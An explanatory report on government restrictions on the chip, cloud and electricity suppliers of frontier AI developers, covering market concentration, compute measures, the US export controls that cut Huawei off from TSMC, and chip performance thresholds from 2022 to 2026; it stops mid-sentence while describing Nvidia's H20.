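# Restrictions on the chip, cloud and energy suppliers of frontier AI developers

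## Who supplies frontier AI developers, and what it means to restrict a supplier

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They need compute, which means the processing capacity used to train and run the models and the chips that provide it, as well as electricity to power the chips. They buy or rent most of this from other firms, which have suppliers of their own.

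A government that wants to limit what a developer can build can regulate the developer directly or restrict its suppliers. A supplier restriction is a legal duty or ban on a firm that sells chips, computing time or electricity, intended to limit what the firm's customer can do. Some restrictions forbid a sale or require a licence for it. Others impose a know-your-customer duty, which requires the supplier to establish who its customer is, who owns the customer and how the customer will use the service.

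The effect of restricting a supplier depends largely on how many suppliers there are. If one or a few firms control a step in the supply chain and buyers cannot quickly replace them, that step is a chokepoint, and an order to a single company can stop every buyer that depends on it. An order to one of dozens of sellers has less effect because its customers can buy from another.

### From lithography machine to power line

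Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. ASML's customers are foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*.

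A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor to do this, and advanced packaging joins the two into an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Cloud companies install accelerators by the tens of thousands in data centres and rent out the capacity. The few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. Every data centre also needs a power supply.

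Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, while cloud services score only 1,410. For some steps, only the leading firm's market share is available. The table below gives the latest figure for each step, using newer data than Akimitsu's where they exist.

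| Step | Supplier | Share | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Sole maker (Akimitsu) |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Factories in Taiwan | 92% | Labelled 2025, but with a 2021 source (Akimitsu) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 2025 (Akimitsu) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% together, about 57% for the largest | 2025 (Akimitsu) |
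| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 62.5% of computing power shipped | April–June 2026 (Hindustan Times) |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% of revenue | July–September 2026 (Synergy Research Group) |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | No comparable share | |

The accelerator figure needs the most care because estimates of Nvidia's share differ. Akimitsu puts it at about 86 per cent, which would make Nvidia nearly as hard to avoid as TSMC. The paper's text attributes that figure to a 2021 report on the chip supply chain, but the notes to its table attribute it to unnamed analysts. The 62.5 per cent figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which puts Google's share at 25.4 per cent. Squaring and adding those two shares gives an index of about 4,550, compared with roughly 7,400 for an 86 per cent share alone. The market is still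 very concentrated by the agencies' standard, but a rule that bound only Nvidia would now not cover more than a third of the new computing power.

Nvidia's share is lower still in estimates that use other measures. UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026) reports a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES that Nvidia will ship 33.1 per cent of accelerators in 2027, but this is a share of units, so a small chip counts as much as a large one. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia has 39 per cent of future computing agreements with leading developers, down from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025. Computing power shipped is the better measure of what a restriction would withhold today, since the agreements are promises about later years.

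Market share also doesn't measure how quickly a buyer can switch suppliers, which is half of what makes a chokepoint. The JPMorgan report cites one AI developer that needed six to twelve months to get models running on chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in graphics processors, and a year later needed only three days. One developer's account is weak evidence, and an investment strategist in the Hindustan Times article says Google's chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), cannot replace Nvidia's across the board. Even if switching does get easier, many of the alternatives are made in the same TSMC factories, so competition among chip designers does not reduce dependence on TSMC.

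The cloud figure has a clearer origin. Akimitsu gives three firms a combined 63 per cent, which matches Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025. Amazon had 29 per cent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, which add up to 62 because of rounding. The squares of those three shares add up to 1,410, which is exactly Akimitsu's index. A year later the shares were 26, 19 and 16 per cent, or 61 per cent together, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), which uses Synergy's newer data. The same calculation with those shares gives 1,293.

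Cloud revenue is a loose guide to AI compute because AI-specific services make up only about a third of it. Ownership of the chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimates don't cover most of 2026, and newer cloud companies may have reversed the trend since then.

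Electricity does not fit the index because no single supplier controls the market. The scarce things are grid connections and permits. Akimitsu reports that a typical new US power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 per cent. A local authority with no say over chips can therefore delay a data centre, unless the developer generates power on site.

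Akimitsu adds a point about price that helps explain why supplier restrictions take the form of bans and licences. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so doubling the price of an input that makes up 1 per cent of the cost adds about 1 per cent. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, is a tiny part of a chip's cost, and China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply. A higher gallium price would barely affect a chipmaker's costs, but withholding gallium can stop production. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Higher accelerator prices, by contrast, significantly raise a data centre's costs, because hardware makes up most of the full cost of running one.

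### Which developer depends on which supplier

The developers at the end of this chain differ in how much compute they have and who supplies it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used model) that would match a fleet's peak performance. The supplier column also draws on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

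| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | Where it comes from, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Almost all rented, from clouds such as Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Almost all rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google, with CoreWeave and xAI added in 2026 |
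| Meta | 996,000 | Mostly its own fleet, plus rentals from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis, Tennessee |

The estimates are rough, especially for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. The division between developers that rent compute and those that own it is much more certain. It also matters more here, because a rule that binds only companies selling compute to outside customers would reach nearly all the capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic but almost none of Google DeepMind's.

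*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes duties for cloud providers and defines a compute provider to include a company that supplies only itself. Otherwise, a developer could escape the duties by classing its usage as internal. The definition would cover Meta and xAI as well as Google. Without it, a cloud rule would favor leading developers that own their hardware over those that don't.

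AI developers that own their data centers still have to buy chips, so a restriction on chip sales would affect Meta and xAI as well as the clouds that serve OpenAI. Google is a partial exception. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of its compute comes from TPUs it designs itself, while the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia. Google still needs outside factories and memory makers to build those chips.

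Some frontier developers also supply one another with computing capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google rents capacity to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which are its rivals, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, has begun renting capacity to Google. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 SpaceX and Anthropic had entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts their market shares at 3 and 2 per cent respectively. An order requiring cloud suppliers to inspect or cut off their customers may therefore put one frontier developer in charge of policing another when it has a commercial interest in the result.

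Having several suppliers also gives a developer some protection. If the government stops one cloud company from serving OpenAI, four others remain, but OpenAI would have to outbid other customers for their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, to recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and to many other uses. A displaced developer could in principle bid for some of that capacity. The estimate also implies that a restriction on all AI chips would mostly affect customers who train no frontier models.

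### Why compute looks like a point of control

Training a frontier model takes algorithms, data, skilled people and compute. Governments have tended to restrict compute. Akimitsu, following work by Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projects that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people. That much power is hard to hide, as are the buildings and cooling that go with it. A seller can also deny chips to a particular buyer, which isn't possible with a published algorithm. Chips can be counted, as can the hours for which a customer rents them.

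Belfield compares the concentration of the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Sales are also concentrated among a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A regulator that monitored sales to those customers would see a large part of the trade.

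Proponents of the analogy admit that it has limits. Belfield's argument assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable models and that training will stay at a few large sites. The case would weaken if algorithms became much more efficient or if developers could spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat both possibilities as core difficulties in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might together complete a training run too large for any single site. Partly for that reason, they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres.

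These two weaknesses threaten different aims. Frontier developers have kept buying hardware, and OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. That is decent evidence that a developer still needs a very large and visible fleet of hardware to lead. But better algorithms let later developers match a given capability with fewer operations, so this growth is not evidence that compute controls can keep that capability out of reach permanently. A supplier restriction is more likely to hold a developer back from the frontier than to keep it from ever reaching a fixed level of ability.

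How quickly a restriction affects an AI developer depends on which supplier the government restricts. A ban on new chip sales slows a developer's growth, but the chips it already owns keep working. If a cloud company ends a rental, the customer loses capacity it is using that day. OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed to both risks, while developers that own their chips are exposed mainly to the slower effects of a sales ban.

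### Measuring a chip and measuring a training run

Restrictions need units, and two recur in the rules. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US regulatory measure of a chip's power. Roughly, it is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

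1,980 × 8 = 15,840.

The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but the multiplier doubles, so the score stays the same. A chip's score therefore doesn't depend on which kind of arithmetic its maker advertises. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), so its TPP is around 36,400.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, at 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. He describes 10^26 as the level at which extra official scrutiny had come to begin by 2024. To see what that takes, suppose an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and runs for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million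 seconds:

4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations per chip.

A single H100 could therefore match GPT-2's training compute in about two months. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. That was an enormous number when GPT-4 came out, but by the end of 2025 it was about a twentieth of xAI's fleet, the smallest of the five fleets.

Anyone can check a chip's TPP before it is sold, but training compute builds up over weeks, and only the people operating the machines can observe it. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do so with information they mostly already have, such as billing records and basic data on hardware use. A provider could probably use this information to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and count the operations. It would need access to the customer's code and data to confirm what data the customer trained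 on. Each provider also sees only its own machines, so a developer that splits a training run between two clouds could stay under a threshold in each provider's records while exceeding it in total.

### How narrow a restriction is, and how far it reaches

One way to narrow a restriction is to name the customers it covers. The best-known example is the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. Organisations on the list may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A ban on named customers doesn't affect other buyers, but it encourages diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a buyer or country without the required licence, often through a company that is not on the list.

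A size threshold covers anyone above a certain TPP, training compute or power demand. Belfield sees this as the way to spare most of the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. But a fixed threshold that covers one or two projects when the government sets it may cover dozens a few years later. Belfield therefore expects the compute threshold to rise over time, which requires someone to keep raising it.

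End-use controls, which restrict an item according to what it will be used for, are the most precise restrictions in principle but the hardest to apply, because the same accelerators serve many purposes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. A supplier told to block training but allow other uses would have to know what its customer's machines are doing.

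Duration is the simplest limit to write down. The harm done by a restriction of a given length depends on how fast the field is moving, and in a fast-growing field even a temporary restriction can do lasting damage to a company's position. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million during 2025, so one year without new capacity would have left it with less than a quarter of what it actually had.

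Even with these limits, a restriction may not stay narrow in practice. Suppliers facing heavy penalties often refuse lawful business rather than risk breaking a rule, which is known as overcompliance. When a handful of firms supply nearly everyone, overcompliance by one of them can cut off many customers the rule was not meant to cover.

A government has the clearest authority over facilities on its own territory. The United States can regulate xAI's data centres in Memphis, or the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, because they are on US soil. Control over power connections is likewise limited to a government's own territory. The obvious way for a developer to avoid these controls is to rent a data centre abroad.

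A headquarters test closes part of that gap by giving a company the nationality of the country where it or its ultimate parent is based, wherever it operates. The five hyperscalers that own 71 per cent of AI compute are all American, so a US rule based on nationality could cover their chips in overseas data centres. The test can also apply to customers, including a foreign company's subsidiary in a third country.

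Neither basis gives Washington authority over ASML's factory in the Netherlands or TSMC's in Taiwan, so it relies instead on the origin of the technology. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, and the de minimis rule exempts foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled US content. Akimitsu observes that concentration is greatest at the steps American antitrust law cannot reach, which leaves export controls and industrial policy as the remaining tools. The most powerful chokepoints are mostly foreign, so to use them the United States must either assert authority over what other countries' companies do at home or persuade their governments to impose the restriction.

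## How Huawei was cut off from its chipmaker

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, designs many of its own chips through a subsidiary called HiSilicon. Until 2020 it relied on TSMC to manufacture the most advanced ones, and Huawei's orders made up about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 but had no authority over TSMC, which went on supplying Huawei for another sixteen months.

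### The listing of May 2019

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. It did so because US prosecutors had accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran, not because of artificial intelligence. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the official notice in the Federal Register, cites the indictment. It justifies listing the affiliates, which were in 26 destinations, by stating that Huawei would otherwise use them to get round the restriction.

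That worry arises because, for most of the list's history, a listing covered only the legal entities it named, so BIS had to keep adding names, including 46 more Huawei affiliates in August 2019. BIS did not automatically extend listings to foreign companies at least half owned by listed entities until September 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025). Within weeks, BIS suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) records an extension of the suspension.

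The bigger weakness was the listing's limited coverage of foreign-made goods. Suppliers needed a licence to send Huawei anything "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations that BIS enforces. This covered American goods anywhere in the world and foreign goods that met one of two tests. The first was the de minimis rule, which for China generally applied when American content made up more than 25 per cent of a product's value. A processor made in Taiwan fell well below that threshold, because the American machines used to etch and inspect a chip do not become part of it.

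The second test was the foreign direct product rule as it then stood. It applied to items controlled for national security reasons and to certain military and space goods, and also depended on the destination country. An ordinary phone processor fell into neither category, so TSMC concluded that it could lawfully keep shipping, and it did. BIS also softened the listing for American suppliers with a 90-day temporary licence for limited purposes, described in Mondaq's *US Government Restricts Certain Exports To Huawei And Affiliates* (2019). It renewed the licence repeatedly until August 2020.

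### How one American machine brings a foreign chip under US law

In May 2020 BIS added a footnote to Huawei's entries that created a version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone. For a chip made at a foundry in Taiwan, the rule sets out the following series of conditions (Federal Register, 2020).

1. The foundry uses equipment that is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software. A machine built outside the United States counts if its maker relied on that technology.
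2. The equipment is essential to producing the chip. Testing equipment is included.
3. Huawei or a listed affiliate produced or developed the chip's design.
4. The foundry knows that the chip is destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate.

If all four conditions hold, the foundry needs a US licence, even though the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The listed technology and software came from the regulations' categories for electronics, computers and telecommunications. Some of it was so lightly controlled that most foreign buyers could ordinarily receive it without a licence.

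A parallel provision covered chip designs. Engineers lay out modern chips with electronic design automation software, and the leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, develop much of theirs in the United States. If Huawei used such software, the resulting design file also came under US law.

Unlike the de minimis rule, this rule applies regardless of how large the American contribution is. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply machines for many of them. One essential machine is enough to bring a chip within the rule. To avoid it, a foundry would have to replace every such machine, along with every foreign-built one that derives from listed American technology. BIS says in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that making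 advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. The agency has an interest in saying so, but TSMC's conduct is good evidence that it was right about the leading foundry. TSMC stopped taking new Huawei orders once the rule took effect. It used the transition period to deliver chips that were already in production on 15 May, and stopped shipping by 14 September.

Under the third condition, Huawei could no longer have its own designs made, but it could still buy a standard processor designed by another company, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. BIS removed that option on 17 August 2020. Visual Compliance's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* lists three changes: more affiliates on the list, a much narrower replacement for the temporary licence, and a revised direct product rule. The revised rule applied whether or not Huawei had designed the chip, as long as the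 chip would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered, or Huawei was a party to the sale in any role. BIS has since reused this wording for other targets, including Chinese chip factories in December 2024, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains.

| Sale to Huawei by a foreign supplier | After May 2019 | After May 2020 | After August 2020 |
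|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that Huawei designed, made by TSMC | Allowed if US content was small | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Standard chip that another company designed | Allowed if US content was small | Allowed if US content was small | Licence needed |

Under a licence requirement, the US government can still allow some sales. From late 2020 it let Qualcomm, an American chip designer, sell Huawei processors for 4G phones but not for phones that use the faster 5G networks. It revoked those permissions in 2024.

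### What Huawei lost and what it rebuilt

Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and 189 million in 2020, according to the research firm IDC. Analysts estimate that it shipped around 35 million in 2021. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, and its revenue from consumer products halved, from 483 billion to 243 billion, according to its annual reports.

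The direct product rule was not the only cause of the collapse in Huawei's phone sales. Huawei had already lost access to Google's apps because of the 2019 listing, which hurt its sales outside China. It also sold its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020, so later totals exclude Honor's phones. But Huawei sold Honor largely because it could not get enough chips for it, and the collapse came as Huawei used up the chips it had stockpiled before September 2020.

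TSMC suffered much less than Huawei. Other customers took over the capacity that Huawei had used, and TSMC's revenue rose in both 2020 and 2021. Having other buyers waiting made it easier for TSMC to comply, since a chokepoint supplier in that position can lose a large customer without losing much income.

Huawei then moved its designs to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Foundries label each generation of their process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. In October 2020 Huawei had launched a phone with the Kirin 9000, a 5-nanometre processor made by TSMC. Its next major processor, the Kirin 9000S, appeared in August 2023. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process. Huawei now had a capable domestic chip, though it was a generation behind the TSMC one. The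 company's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, about 3 per cent below its 2020 level.

TSMC also made the first version of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI accelerator, on a 7-nanometre process, and SMIC took over production of later versions. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, puts two processor dies in one package (a die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer). It performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 12,800, or four fifths of an H100's.

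Huawei is limited more by the number of chips it can make than by the quality of each one. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025, while defending the controls, that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg reported later that year that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. In peak performance, 600,000 910Cs would equal only about 485,000 H100s. That is less than xAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and Huawei has to serve most of the Chinese market.

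Huawei's next chip was not a major advance either. Its September 2025 roadmap scheduled the first Ascend 950 for early 2026, with a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at 36,000 and its B300 at 54,000. Huawei can make up some of the difference by linking very large numbers of chips, but that takes a lot of electricity and uses up the chips it is short of.

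### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei anyway

In October 2024 TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies in this way. Lennart Heim, a co-author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, most of them probably for Huawei. Both figures are unaudited outside estimates, but even 2 million dies, at two per chip, would be enough for about a million 910Cs, or five years of production at Kessler's ceiling.

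The law already covered these dies. TSMC had made them with American tools, so it would have needed a licence if it had known they were going to Huawei. The restriction failed because it depended on TSMC knowing the destination, and the customer named on the order was not on the list of names that TSMC checked.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to help foundries spot such orders by telling them to treat a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS explained in its 2025 rule why this didn't work. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die just under the warning level and have a separate packaging company combine it with others into a more powerful product. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from examining the customer's design file, and even with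 the file the foundry might not be able to work out the finished chip's performance.

### From a named target to a presumption

BIS's answer, in January 2025, was the foundry due diligence rule. It added 16 companies to the Entity List at about the same time, Sophgo among them, but the new rule did not depend on the list. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, and with enough transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry or the packaging company has to overcome that presumption before it can ship without a licence. (Logic chips process data, as opposed to storing it.)

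WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways to show that a chip is exempt. A designer that BIS has vetted can attest that the chip is below the performance limit. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, can attest to the number of transistors in the finished product. A packaging company on BIS's approved list can do the same. The basic limit was 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, but most phone and car chips were well below the limit, so this exempted a great deal of ordinary trade.

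The rule began with 24 approved packaging companies and 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and MediaTek. Other designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States could count as "authorised" if they had no ultimate parent in China or another restricted destination. These designers had to answer a questionnaire, which the foundry passed to BIS along with quarterly reports of their purchases. The warning signs on the form include a freight company named as the final destination and a customer who appears to be overpaying.

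BIS gave the foundries this work because few of them can make the chips, so a handful of companies could report on a much larger number of designers. That concentration made the restriction easier to administer, though the presumption also covers thousands of designs that have nothing to do with Huawei.

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026 a designer would have needed to apply for full approval, and the status would have lapsed 180 days after the application. A few days before that date, BIS moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to have more time to process applications, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

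BIS then tightened the presumption in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about rented chips. It removed the two packaging routes for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or other restricted countries, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers must now be approved or authorised, whatever their packaging company attests. Foundries have to check a designer's location and its parent separately (National Law Review, 2026). A second provision requires a licence to ship a restricted data-centre chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

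This is meant to stop a Chinese company from placing orders through a shell company in a third country, which is close to what happened with Sophgo, although Sophgo was openly Chinese. But it also hurts many other companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without full approval face immediate disruption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports fears of lost business at Samsung's foundry and at South Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from designers in third countries quickly.

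There are also early signs of overcompliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese chip designers while it checked them. An unnamed source said that processors for phones and self-driving cars were affected. TSMC has not confirmed this, and the number and length of the delays are unknown. If the report is right, a restriction that began with Huawei and 68 affiliates is now delaying chips for customers who are not suspected of wrongdoing.

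### Did the cut-off speed up China's own chipmaking?

Critics of US export controls argue that the controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that export controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. He was referring mainly to the country-wide limits on AI chips that began in 2022, and Nvidia had sales to lose, but the argument fits Huawei better than most companies. Before 2020, TSMC's process was better than SMIC's, so Huawei had little reason to give SMIC its best designs. Afterwards Huawei had no alternative to SMIC, which gained a large customer whose engineers could help improve its process. Huawei's spending on research and development rose from 132 billion yuan in 2019 to 180 billion in 2024.

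Some of SMIC's progress would have come anyway, though it is hard to know how much. China had set up a national fund to build its chip industry in 2014, five years before the listing, and SMIC was already working on more advanced processes.

The delay to Huawei is easier to document because its products have release dates. In late 2025 TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030, made with SMIC's newest process, and judged that process still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. More than five years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei had not fully regained the level of manufacturing technology it was using in 2020, while TSMC had started production at 2 nanometres. The direct product rule was only partly responsible for the delay. It pushed Huawei towards SMIC, but separate controls on lithography machines made it much harder for SMIC to catch up.

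The cut-off probably gave Chinese foundries business and urgency they would otherwise have lacked, as the critics argue, but it probably didn't leave Huawei better off. The Sophgo dies are the strongest evidence that Huawei didn't benefit. If the outside estimates are roughly correct, Huawei was still getting millions of TSMC dies four years after the cut-off, even though SMIC was already making chips for it.

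## US chip export limits by performance and by country, 2022 to 2026

The restriction on Huawei depended on knowing who the customer was. In October 2022 the United States also restricted exports of the most powerful chips to all buyers in China, because civilian and military customers use the same chips. The aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was to stop certain foreign military and intelligence services from using advanced AI for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

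A performance limit is public, so a chip designer can aim just below it. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China so that each fell outside the rules then in force, and the US government later changed the rules to cover each one. The table gives the three measurements that mattered. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and memory bandwidth is how fast it reads its own memory.

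| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
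| H200 | 15,840 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | BIS presumes it will refuse a licence |

### The 2022 thresholds and the chips built to fit them

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its link speed was exactly 600, so it met both conditions.

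The controls did not cover a chip that met only one of the two thresholds. Within about a month, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which kept the H100's full TPP, more than three times the threshold.

Slower links do matter, because a large training run splits its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can partly make up for them in software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report describes how it scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each of the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers in use at any one time) and each token, or fragment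 of text, that it learns from. For V3 that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek did this with chips that Nvidia had sold legally.

Other Chinese companies also bought Nvidia chips, partly because of rumours that the rules would tighten. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth, mostly A800s, for delivery in 2023 and 2024.

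### The 2023 revision and the H20

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 or more was enough to require a licence. This covered both the A800 and the H800. To stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips, BIS also added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more.

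Data-centre chips slightly below these limits fell into a second category, which exporters could send to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection. This category began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 814 square millimetres of silicon:

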